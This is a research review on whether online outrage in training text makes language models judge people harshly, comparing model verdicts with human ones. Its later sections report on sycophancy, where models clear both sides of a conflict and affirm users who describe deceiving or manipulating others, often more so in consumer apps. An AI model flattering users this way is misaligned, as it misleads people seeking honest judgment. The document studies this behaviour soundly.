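Users preferred the political tweets from the chronological feed to this selection. When the researchers reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted to see, there was less anger and less hostility between political camps. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Survey answers are probably closer to people's considered judgment than clicks are, but these users still wanted to see some condemnation of their opponents.

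Anger is only one possible explanation for what X's algorithm promoted in a later experiment. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Posts in the ranked feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. Political activists wrote 27 percent of posts in the ranked feed, compared with 22 percent in the chronological feed, while news organizations wrote 11 percent, compared with 27 percent. Entertainment accounts gained even more than activists and supplied over half of the ranked feed. The researchers didn't measure anger in the posts, and they found no significant effect on affective polarization, the hostility people feel toward the other political side.

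A more targeted change did affect how people felt about the other side. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a field experiment that moved posts expressing hostility toward political opponents, or antidemocratic attitudes, up or down in participants' feeds on X. Seeing hostile posts can therefore at least influence how hostile people feel.

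Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, asked 715 American users about their values and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. Users mostly followed accounts that shared their values, but the posts that X promoted from those accounts tended to go against those values. When the study was repeated, this was true of Democrats but not of Republicans. Posts about following rules became more prominent and posts about caring for others less so. Both effects were small, and a post in favor of rules need not condemn anyone, but this is what one would expect if ranking favored judgment over mercy.

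Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible. People often reply to posts they object to, and X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Replying with an angry correction would then lead the algorithm to show the user more posts that anger them. The evidence is thin, since replies made up only about 65 of the 961 likes, reposts and replies they could analyze.

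### Do moral words make posts spread?

In 2017, Brady and four colleagues reported that each moral-emotional word in a tweet raised its expected retweets by about 20 percent, an effect they called moral contagion. In *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion*, Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel attribute it to people's motives for sharing, the attention such words attract and platform design.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, checked six other collections of tweets for a link between moral-emotional words and more retweets. They found it in two, on COVID-19 and on the Mueller investigation, but the COVID-19 result disappeared once they adjusted for factors such as the number of followers. In tweets about #MeToo, moral-emotional words were associated with fewer retweets.

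Burton and colleagues then tested a deliberately absurd theory, "XYZ contagion", which says that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. By the same statistical standard, the theory held in four of the six collections. In five of the six, counting those letters predicted retweets better than counting moral-emotional words alone. They used the test to show that a correlation in a huge, messy dataset can look convincing even when there is no causal link.

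Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) responded in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* with a new test on 849,266 messages and a meta-analysis of 27 studies from five laboratories. On average, each moral-emotional word was associated with 12 percent more sharing, so a post with three such words would be shared about 40 percent more. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, which is still in progress, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the disputed collections and those from 2017, nine in all. They used a language model instead of a word list to identify moral content, which predicted more retweets in seven of the nine.

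These results make it unlikely that the association is a fluke, though it is smaller than first estimated and absent for some topics. Whether it is causal is still unclear, because more correlations don't answer Burton and colleagues' main objection. They acknowledge that laboratory work seems to support moral contagion.

The effect is also not specific to outrage. The moral-emotional words include "compassion" as well as "kill", and Cheng and colleagues counted moral content of any kind. A heartfelt plea to forgive someone might spread for the same reasons as a demand to fire them.

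### Who writes the hostile posts

Text can misrepresent people even if nobody exaggerates, because some people write far more than others. *Morality in the anthropocene* (Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel, 2024), a review of research on online morality, cites a finding that 10 percent of users write 97 percent of the political posts on Twitter. The most active users also tend to have the most extreme views.

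Severe hostility comes from a small minority of users. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,090 people in three studies for *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Americans systematically overestimate how many social media users contribute to harmful online behavior* that participants thought 43 percent of Reddit users post severely toxic comments and 47 percent of Facebook users share false news. Only 3 to 8.5 percent of users actually produce such content. These figures cover toxic comments and false news, so the share of users who write most of the moral condemnation could be larger.

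Some researchers doubt that the internet makes people more hostile. Robertson and colleagues discuss Bor and Petersen's argument that people are about as hostile online as offline, and that the internet only makes hostile people easier to see. The survey reported in *Social media users experience more political hostility in less economically equal and less democratic societies* found that, across countries, the same status-driven people were hostile online and face to face, which supports this argument. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, attribute every major shift in political hostility on Twitter during the 2020 US election year to offline events, though the most hostile networks magnified them.

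Robertson and colleagues reply that greater visibility is enough to make the online world more hostile than the one people are used to. The objection matters even less for language models. If hostile people post more than others, a corpus will overrepresent hostility whether or not social media makes anyone angrier.

### Deserved outrage

A large amount of online condemnation may still be proportionate. Robertson and colleagues report that people feel more outrage at immoral acts they learn about online than at those they encounter in person, and suggest that the online acts are more extreme. For example, someone who condemns an airline after a passenger is injured while being forcibly removed may be reacting in proportion to what happened.

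Outrage can also serve justice, because it motivates people to punish wrongdoing and act together against it. Robertson and colleagues credit the internet with helping to start protests such as the Arab Spring and Black Lives Matter, and with giving a voice to people the mainstream media may have ignored, although they doubt that online activism changes much policy. *WTF?! Covid-19, indignation, and the internet*, a philosophical paper, adds that indignation shows others what a person stands for, which helps people bond with others who share their values. A corpus without any outrage would misrepresent how people respond to serious wrongs.

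But people are sometimes outraged before they know the facts. One of the five controversies in the classifier's training data began with a video in which high-school students appeared to harass a Native American man. Later footage suggested that the encounter was more complicated, and several news outlets issued retractions. The early condemnations stay on the web, and a corpus may contain many more of them than corrections.

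### From angry text to punishment

The studies of posts and feeds didn't measure how severely people wanted to punish anyone. Brady and colleagues' classifier treats a tweet that blames someone the same as one that demands a punishment. None of the five outraged tweets they print as examples proposes a penalty. The tweets' writers call someone a liar or a disgrace, or call an airline's conduct unacceptable. A model trained on many such tweets might learn to call Peter's conduct disgraceful without learning whether he should apologize or lose his job.

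Condemnation might still lead to harsher punishment if people join in because others have. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* reports that people feel more punitive when they think others condemn the same person. It suggests that a few people who strongly condemn someone online could draw in others until the punishment becomes excessive, but leaves it to future experiments to establish when this happens. Some onlookers instead come to sympathize with the target, as in the paradox of viral outrage. If they don't say so, the thread a model is trained on will contain the anger but not their sympathy.

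## How much condemnation reaches a training corpus

An angry thread about Peter can affect a model only if it ends up in the model's training corpus. Developers discard most of the web pages they start with, and much of what they keep is about software, science or shopping. Published descriptions of corpora cover sources, formats and toxic language but don't measure moral outrage, so readers have to estimate its share.

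### What open corpora contain

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, an archive of over 250 billion web pages. Some of the best-documented corpora are those the Allen Institute for AI publishes for its Olmo models. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe an early one in *Dolma*. The corpus holds about 3 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. Web pages supply 81 percent of them. Reddit supplies 2.9 percent, or 89 billion tokens, about fifteen times as many as the public-domain books in the corpus.

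The institute's later corpora have no separate Reddit source. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists seven sources for OLMo 2: web pages, encyclopedias, code and four kinds of academic or mathematical text. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), web pages make up 76 percent of Dolma 3, the successor to Dolma, academic PDFs 14 percent and code 7 percent. The developers also raised the proportion of web pages about science and software, because small test models trained on such a mixture did better on benchmarks.

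But web pages include forums. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 formats. One format, comment sections, covers forums such as Reddit and comments under news articles and blogs. They also checked how two widely used quality filters, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, change the mixture. The table gives each format's percentage of the text.

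| Format | Cleaned web text | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Essays, editorials and other nonfiction | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Encyclopedic articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |

The FineWeb-Edu filter selects pages for educational value and roughly halves the share of comment sections. The DCLM filter selects pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, and it raises the share of comment sections by half. OLMo 2's developers used web pages selected with a DCLM filter, so comment sections may make up about an eighth of its web text. The true share could be higher, because each page gets only one label, so the comments under a long article count as part of the article.

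Most comments don't condemn anyone. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) collected comments from 12 Reddit forums where they expected to find many moral concerns, including forums for confessions and relationship advice. Moral sentiment was still too rare for a random sample to contain enough of it, so they took half their sample from the 5 percent of comments with the most moral vocabulary.

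Dolma 3 contains 4.51 trillion tokens of web pages. If 8.3 percent of that is comment sections, and 2 percent of the text in them condemns somebody, the condemnation comes to about 7.5 billion tokens, or 0.13 percent of the corpus. The 2 percent is a guess, and blogs and editorials would add more, but it's hard to see how a corpus like this could be outrage-heavy as a whole.

The argument's first premise is about the balance between condemnation and other reactions in text about wrongdoing, not about outrage's share of the whole corpus. If a developer doubles the amount of code in a corpus, that share shrinks, but the text about colleagues stealing credit still contains the same mixture of anger and forgiveness. Counts of sources and formats can't measure that balance.

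Outsiders can't estimate, even roughly, how much condemnation the leading commercial models were trained on. Soldaini and colleagues noted that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their pretraining data, not even its size. The International AI Safety Report still found disclosure limited and inconsistent in 2026. If a developer bought posts directly from a social media company, they could make up a far larger share of its corpus than they do of Dolma.

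### What filters remove

Toxic language is the closest thing to outrage that researchers have measured across whole corpora. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an automatic classifier flagged 16.5 percent of the documents in OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. It flagged 8.3 percent in the Pile, a corpus from mixed sources, and 5.8 percent in C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl. But it flagged 10.5 percent in a collection of academic papers. Papers are unlikely to be more abusive than web pages, so many of those flags are probably mistakes.

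The simplest way to remove toxic language is with a list of forbidden words or websites. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that C4's developers used both kinds of list. A word list removes a comment that calls someone an obscene name, but it also removes a comment that quotes the insult to object to it.

Other developers train classifiers, as Soldaini and colleagues did for Dolma. They used comments that people had labeled for toxicity to train one classifier to recognize hateful text and another to recognize sexual or otherwise unsuitable text. They then deleted every sentence in Dolma's web pages that scored above a threshold and kept the rest of each page. If a commenter wrote, "Peter is a worthless piece of garbage. He should lose his job and never work in this field again," such a filter might delete the first sentence and keep the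 second. The corpus would then contain the demand for severe punishment but not the insult that showed the writer's anger.

Polite condemnation is likely to pass through toxicity filters. The classifier in *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) is meant to give high scores to obscene language, threats, insults and hate speech about people's identity. "I'm sorry, but what Peter did is theft, and I don't see how anyone there can trust him again" contains none of these. Neither does a tweet calling an airline's conduct unacceptable, which Brady and colleagues gave as an example of outrage. Toxicity filters may therefore make a corpus sound calmer while leaving its moral judgments almost as harsh.

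Quality filters favor some formats over others but aren't designed to remove moral judgments. Both filters in the table increase the share of essays and editorials, which can contain long, well-written condemnations of people but also pleas for mercy. How a filter affects the balance between the two would depend on the content of the essays it selects, which the format labels don't show.

### How silence distorts the record

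Filters can remove text, but they can't add the views of people who wrote nothing. Suppose ten people read about Peter. One is furious and writes five comments condemning him, while the other nine are indifferent and write nothing. All the comments condemn Peter, though only one of the ten readers does. This is recording bias, in which the people who react most strongly write the most text.

If *a* angry readers write *c* comments each and *b* other readers write *d* comments each, the share of comments that condemn is *ac* / (*ac* + *bd*). In the example that is 5 / (5 + 0), or 100 percent. If the nine wrote an average of 0.2 comments each, all of them mild, the share would still be 5 / (5 + 1.8), or 74 percent. In that case the angry reader writes 25 times as much as the average other reader, but the gap can be much wider. If 10 percent of Twitter users write 97 percent of the political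 posts, as Robertson and colleagues report, users in that group write about 290 times as many political posts, on average, as other users.

A commenter on a web forum made a similar point about arguments. People who keep talking past each other produce a lot of training data, while people who notice that the argument is going nowhere and stop produce much less. A corpus would then contain many more examples of people continuing a quarrel than of people dropping one.

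Removing duplicates corrects only part of the problem. Dolma 3's developers deleted exact copies, near-copies and long repeated passages, which reduced its web pages from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. If a hundred sites had copied a news story about a scandal, only one or a few versions would remain. But if they were all worded differently, the angry reader's five comments and the hundreds of rebukes in a pile-on would all remain.

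The bias may be weaker than the example suggests. A text's share of the training data depends on its length, so one 2,000-word essay urging forgiveness contributes as much as forty 50-word comments. People also write out of other strong feelings, including sympathy for someone who has made a mistake. The example shows how a corpus could exaggerate condemnation, but not how much real corpora do.

### A forum built for judging

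Of all the text in a corpus, posts and comments from r/AmItheAsshole (AITA) might seem the likeliest to consist mostly of condemnation. On this Reddit forum, people describe a conflict they were in and strangers decide who was at fault. The rules require direct replies to give one of four verdicts. Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021), in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, collected 1,260,818 of these verdicts on 7,500 posts from 2017 to 2019, leaving out posts with fewer than 50 comments.

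The verdict was "Not the Asshole" in 57 percent of the comments and "No assholes here" in another 7 percent, so 64 percent cleared the person who had asked. Another 30 percent blamed that person alone, and the remaining 6 percent blamed everyone involved. These are shares of comments, so a post with thousands of replies counts for more than a post with 50.

A forum devoted to judging people can therefore be fairly kind to those who ask for judgment. Posters have an advantage, though, since they choose which conflicts to describe and tell only their own side. If Anna posted to ask whether she was wrong to report Peter to the directors, most replies would probably clear her, and many would condemn him.

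The forum has a separate verdict for conflicts where nobody is at fault, so clearing the poster with "Not the Asshole" usually means blaming someone else. On that reading, about 93 percent of the verdicts blame at least one person. Botzer and colleagues also trained a classifier on the verdicts and applied it to ten other Reddit forums. Many of the posters it counted as cleared had described how someone wronged them, and the replies often combined sympathy for the poster with outrage at the other party.

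A model trained on these threads might learn to side with whoever tells the story, which could make it lenient toward Anna and harsh toward Peter. Conflicts with a culprit are also overrepresented in the threads, because people seldom ask strangers to judge a conflict they have already settled.

AITA is a small part of any large corpus. The verdicts that Botzer and colleagues collected average 57 words each, or about 72 million words in total. Dolma contains 72 billion words of Reddit text, a thousand times as many.

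### Matching moral explanations to documents

The training data of the Olmo models is public, so researchers can search it for the words that a model uses. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a tool for this, described in *OLMoTrace*. The tool finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps only the most distinctive ones, which tend to be long or contain rare words, and at most about one for every twenty tokens of the answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents containing each passage and ranks them by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and the answer.

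*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 26,382 English answers to moral questions from a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. The model had to reason step by step and then say whether an action was permissible. Only about 3.1 percent of the tokens in its answers belonged to a matched passage, though the limit on how many passages the tool keeps may partly explain the low figure. Of the matched text, 86 percent was in the step-by-step reasoning and about 1 percent was in the final decision, which is usually too short to contain a distinctive phrase.

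More than 90 percent of the retrieved documents came from the web pages in OLMo 2's training data. The ten retrieved most often included a textbook chapter on ethical decisions in management, a debate about utilitarianism and several pages from a Christian pastor's blog. None was a thread in which strangers judge someone's conduct, going by Farid and colleagues' descriptions. That isn't surprising, since many of the matched passages were terms from moral philosophy, words from the question or stock phrases such as "Step 1:".

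Post-training data accounted for 2.8 percent of the retrieved documents, but only about 0.05 percent of all the documents the tool searches, by Liu and colleagues' count. It turned up roughly fifty times as often as its size would suggest. Farid and colleagues think later training data may match more often because its explanations are written in a style closer to the model's own. If so, the matches show where the model learned to set out an argument rather than where it learned what to condemn.

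The case study is evidence that the model doesn't simply copy verdicts from angry comments, but it can't show whether those comments influenced the verdicts in some other way. Suppose the model calls Peter's conduct "a serious breach of trust", and the tool finds this phrase in a company's press release. The model might have used the same words without the press release, because thousands of other documents contain similar ones. The answer's severity might come from a million forum comments that share no distinctive phrase with it, and the tool would retrieve none of them.

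Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of an answer. Other methods estimate how much each training document influenced a model's output, but they require too much computation for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

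## Wrongness and blame: models' verdicts compared with people's

Researchers can compare a model's verdicts with people's even when nobody can trace the model's to particular training documents. If outrage in training text makes models judge too harshly, they should rate acts as more wrong than people do and blame people more readily. So far, models rate some kinds of acts as more wrong than people do and others as less wrong. When someone describes an everyday quarrel and asks who was at fault, most models blame that person less often than people do.

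### How wrong is the act?

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models from six companies a survey that a representative sample of Americans had answered for a study published in 2015. Respondents rate how wrong each of its 116 short scenes is, from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong").

In most of the scenes, someone breaks one of six kinds of norm from moral foundations theory, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of moral intuition. A boy who laughs at an amputee violates care, a student who copies answers in an exam violates fairness, and a man who tells his fiancée to switch to his political party violates liberty. An employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year violates loyalty, and a girl who takes the car after curfew, against her father's orders, violates authority. The sixth kind, sanctity,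 covers acts that people find degrading even when they harm nobody.

On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less wrong. The largest gap was on loyalty. Most models also rated harmless oddities, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, at about 0, which was lower than people's ratings.

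Averaging all of a model's ratings can cancel out these differences. A model that is half a point harsher than people on fairness and half a point milder on loyalty would then seem to match them exactly, so a single harshness score can be misleading.

If training text made models harsher about everything, they should have rated all six kinds of violation as more wrong than people did, but they rated three as less wrong. Training text may still have made models harsher about cruelty and unfairness, if those are what people online mostly condemn. Peter violated fairness when he presented Anna's report as his own, so models would probably rate his act as more wrong than people would.

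But politics could explain the same pattern. Liberal Americans give more weight to care and fairness than to the other kinds, while conservatives weigh them more evenly. A model with the values of a liberal American would produce roughly these ratings however much anger its corpus contained. Kirgis could not determine which stage of training caused the differences. Models from the same company gave similar ratings, which Kirgis considers consistent with an effect of post-training. At almost every company, the larger and more capable models' ratings differed more from the public's. The human ratings are at least ten years older than the newest models in the study, so some of the gap could reflect changes in public opinion.

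### Calling a bad excuse immoral

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) found that models answered "morally wrong" far more often than human annotators did. This is weaker evidence of harshness than it looks, because in that part of the study "morally wrong" was a reason for judging an excuse, not a rating of how bad an act was.

The researchers selected 500 short items from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions for testing models. In 100 of them, someone gives an excuse for not doing a duty. Annotators decided whether the excuse was reasonable, then chose one of four descriptions: the duty was impossible to fulfil, the excuse was irrelevant, the case was morally right, or the case was morally wrong. Human annotators chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9 percent of answers). Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 chose "morally wrong" in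 57.0 percent of their answers, and four smaller open models chose it in 55.8 percent.

In one item, a driver is asked whether he is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and he says he isn't because he stole the car. All three annotators and all the models rejected this excuse. Two of the annotators called it irrelevant, since stealing a car doesn't cancel a toll. Every model called the case morally wrong, apparently because of the theft.

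Models and people therefore usually reached the same verdict for different reasons. The three leading models agreed with the majority of annotators on 88 to 94 percent of the excuses. But some models also found a moral wrong where there was hardly any. When someone refused to walk the dog because he had walked it the day before, several models called the excuse morally wrong, while the annotators called it irrelevant. If Peter said he forgot to credit Anna because he was busy, a person might say that being busy is no excuse, while a model might treat the excuse as a further offense. The model's explanation would then sound more severe even if it blamed Peter no more than a person would.

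The leading models were also stricter about what people deserve. In a separate set of items, they chose "not deserved" in 46.0 percent of their answers, compared with 37.3 percent for the annotators. For example, the annotators thought someone who had sold a customer a nice truck could reasonably expect the customer to recommend him, and the leading models did not. Strictness about rewards may have little to do with blame. The comparison also relies on only five annotators, all with a broadly Central European background, and three of them judged each item.

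### Blame on a forum of strangers

Most comparisons of blame use AITA, the Reddit forum for judging personal conflicts. *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2025) tested five models on 847 of the forum's top-rated posts, excluding those with an ambiguous or contested verdict. Each model was prompted to judge impartially whether the poster had behaved badly.

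By majority vote, the models cleared 36.0 percent of the posters the forum had blamed, and they blamed 9.9 percent of those it had cleared. If the models had just been unreliable, they should have made the two mistakes about equally often. Excluding ties, the forum blamed 53 percent of the posters and the models blamed 39 percent.

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on eight models, with 2,000 posters whom the forum had faulted and 2,000 whom it had cleared. On average, the models cleared 44 percent of the faulted posters and blamed 25 percent of the cleared ones. The first five models in the table are from this test, and the other five are from Li and colleagues' test, which used different posts.

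| Model | Faulted posters the model cleared (%) | Cleared posters the model blamed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 37 | 44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18 | 47 |
| o4-mini | 49 | 11 |
| Qwen 3 | 44 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32 | 13 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26 | 25 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash is the clearest exception to the models' leniency. It blamed 82 percent of the posters the forum faulted and 47 percent of those it cleared. Since the two groups were the same size, Gemini blamed 64.5 percent of all posters, compared with 50 percent for the forum and 40.5 percent for the average model. Mistral 7B also blamed slightly more posters than the forum did. Google's models have not been consistently harsh, since the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash cleared faulted posters about as often as it blamed cleared ones.

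GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with the forum about equally often, in 72 and 68 percent of cases, and differed mainly in how readily they blamed people. A single sentence in the prompt can change how readily a model does this. When Cheng, Yu and colleagues asked Llama 4 Scout for direct advice, even if it was critical, the share of posters it cleared among those the forum had blamed fell from 34 to 8 percent. But the share it blamed among those the forum had cleared rose from 38 to 77 percent. A developer who tries to make a lenient model stricter this way could easily end up with a harsh one.

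Some of the leniency may come from what models have learned about the forum. About 64 percent of AITA verdicts clear the poster, so a model that recognizes the format may favor that answer. Suppose a post's details are 1.5 times as common in posts where the forum blamed the poster as in posts where it cleared them. The best guess is still that the forum cleared this poster, by odds of 64 to 54 (36 × 1.5). In a test where half the posters are at fault, this reasoning would produce too many acquittals, and the training text would have made the model milder. This can't be the whole explanation, because models differ widely in leniency even though all of them were probably trained on the forum.

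When Li and colleagues had DeepSeek R1 translate the posts into Chinese, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 blamed the faulted posters much less often, while Claude's verdicts stayed about the same. The translation may have softened the posts.

### Siding with both parties

Models may also be lenient because of sycophancy, the tendency to side with or flatter the person they are talking to. A model that clears a poster whom the forum blamed might be sycophantic or might just have different moral standards. To separate these possibilities, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same work, gives a model both sides of a conflict.

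The researchers took posts in which the forum had cleared the poster and someone else was clearly in the wrong. They had GPT-4o rewrite each post from that other person's point of view, producing 1,591 pairs. If Anna had asked whether she was wrong to report Peter, for example, Peter would ask in the rewritten post whether he was wrong to present her work. The model judged each post separately and could answer only that the narrator was or wasn't at fault.

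On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48 percent of the pairs. The rate was 15 percent for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 percent for GPT-5 and 68 percent for Llama 3 8B. A model that had just learned to condemn wrongdoers should have blamed Peter even when he told the story himself.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated this test on 1,000 pairs with newer models. They tested each model through both the programming interface that developers use and the consumer app. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model cleared both narrators.

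| Model | Programming interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 21 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82 | 43 |

Three of the four models were much more lenient in the app than through the programming interface. Klem and Peters suspect that companies give their apps extra instructions to be warm and supportive, though they could not test this. Most researchers use the programming interface, so they may underestimate how often these three models tell ordinary users that they did nothing wrong.

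The test also has a weakness, because the two posts in a pair don't always describe quite the same events. In one original post, a 15-year-old is angry that his mother went for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the rewritten version, she is going out for "a much-needed night" with her coworkers. Cheng, Yu and colleagues argue that a person would endorse only one side of a conflict. That is probably true of someone who reads both posts, but someone who reads only one might also find its narrator not at fault.

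People also seem to reward this behavior. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 11 models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than people did, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In its experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Developers who train models on ratings like these may teach them to excuse the user. *ELEPHANT* reports that in existing datasets of rated answers to requests for advice, the preferred answers validated the user slightly more often than the rejected ones, 38 percent of the time compared with 33 percent.

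### Gentle words and mild verdicts

Some measures of sycophancy depend more on a reply's wording than on its verdict. When the forum had faulted a poster, the models in *ELEPHANT* validated that poster's feelings or perspective 50 percentage points more often than the top human commenters did. But a reply can contain both sympathy for the pressure Peter was under and blame for taking Anna's work.

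*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual measures count receptiveness, which means acknowledging the other person's view while still disagreeing with it, as sycophancy. When a model rewrote the forum's top comments to be more receptive, they kept the original verdict in 97.9 percent of cases but scored as clearly more sycophantic.

The automatic scoring is also unreliable. In a check by Klem and Peters, GPT-4o classified 53 percent of a set of replies as accepting the user's framing of the conflict, while two human annotators found 31 and 36 percent. These problems make a high overall sycophancy score weak evidence of lenient blame, but they don't affect tests in which a model only gives a verdict on whether someone was at fault.

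Isley and colleagues also asked 200 people to compare original replies with gentler rewrites, all of which told the poster that they were in the wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the gentler versions of human comments 1.5 points higher. Participants who thought the poster was at fault showed the same overall preference, so people can agree with the forum's verdict and still dislike how its members express it. For model-written replies, the gentler versions scored only 0.13 points higher, perhaps because the originals were already fairly gentle.

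### The narrator and the form of the question

How a person tells a story can change a model's verdict even when the conflict stays the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, edited 2,939 AITA posts from early 2025 in various ways and gave them to four models. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

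Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5 percent of the verdicts, about the same share that changed when the models saw the same post again. Changing the point of view altered 24.3 percent. Some of these versions kept the narrator's "I" but dropped the forum's language, and others told the story about "the main person". Both of these versions led the models to blame a single party less often and everyone or no one more often.

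The researchers also added sentences meant to influence the verdict. Models blamed narrators more, by 4.3 percentage points, when the narrators reported that others thought they had overreacted. They also blamed narrators more, by 1.9 points, when the narrators insisted that they had done nothing wrong. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. After he said he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him, whereas a purely sycophantic model would have accepted his word.

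The form of the prompt mattered even more. The researchers tested this on a smaller sample, balanced to include many cases of every kind of blame. When the prompt asked for a verdict followed by an explanation, the models placed the fault on the narrator alone in 38.2 percent of the unedited posts. When the models received only the story, with no instruction to judge it, that share fell to 9.2 percent. In 21.0 percent of the replies to the story alone, the models gave no verdict, and many of the other replies offered sympathy and practical advice.

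Another model inferred the verdicts from these free replies, which is hard. Two people who sorted a sample into the five verdicts agreed only 66 percent of the time, though they agreed 89 percent of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. The drop from 38 to 9 percent is large even with some sorting errors.

This limits what we can learn about ordinary conversations from any test that forces a verdict. Someone who complains to a chatbot about a bad day at work may get no moral judgment, but could get a harsh one by asking who was at fault. Asking for the explanation before the verdict also changed 22.8 percent of the answers and made the models somewhat more likely to spread the blame or assign none. A finding that a model is harsh or lenient therefore depends partly on the prompt used.

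### More thinking, mostly the same verdicts

People's considered judgments can differ from their first reactions, and the same may be true of models. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested this by giving five models 100 moral scenarios with and without thinking mode, which lets a model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The verdict changed in 1 percent of the scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 percent for Qwen3.5.

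Repeating a question with the same setting also changed the verdict in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, so thinking may have had even less effect than these figures suggest. Madur used the lightest form of reasoning each company offered, and Claude wrote an average of only 33 tokens of reasoning, about a sentence or two. These results therefore don't show whether longer reasoning would make a model harsher or milder. Madur also wrote the scenarios alone and didn't compare the verdicts with people's.

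Other evidence on reasoning is mixed, and more deliberation doesn't reliably lead models to one settled answer. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was less likely to side with both narrators in the *ELEPHANT* pairs. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that four reasoning models still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts when the form of the question changed. In nearly half of the reasoning the researchers could read, the model tried to check or reconsider its conclusion. These attempts were most common where verdicts were least stable, probably because those cases were hard.

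### Do models excuse the speaker and condemn the person described?

Kirgis's models rated strangers' acts, while models given AITA posts judge the person asking. The results may differ because models side with whoever tells the story, as AITA threads might teach them to, and condemn the other people described in it.

Several results fit this. Many models clear the narrator on both sides of a conflict. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's full set of posts, models blamed only the other party in 55.6 percent of their original verdicts. But the forum's members also usually side with the poster, so a model could give this verdict often and be right by the forum's standard. The yes-or-no verdicts in *ELEPHANT* are also inconclusive, because a model that clears both Anna and Peter might have judged that neither did anything wrong.

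Retelling a story in the third person is a better test. The narrator becomes someone the user describes, so models should judge that person more harshly if their leniency comes from favoring the user. When Cheng, Yu and colleagues did this, the share of pairs in which GPT-4o cleared both sides fell from 40 to 35 percent. It fell from 68 to 64 percent for Llama 3 8B and rose from 67 to 68 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the leniency remained when the user was no longer in the story. These models seem either to favor whoever's point of view the story takes or to avoid blaming people in general.

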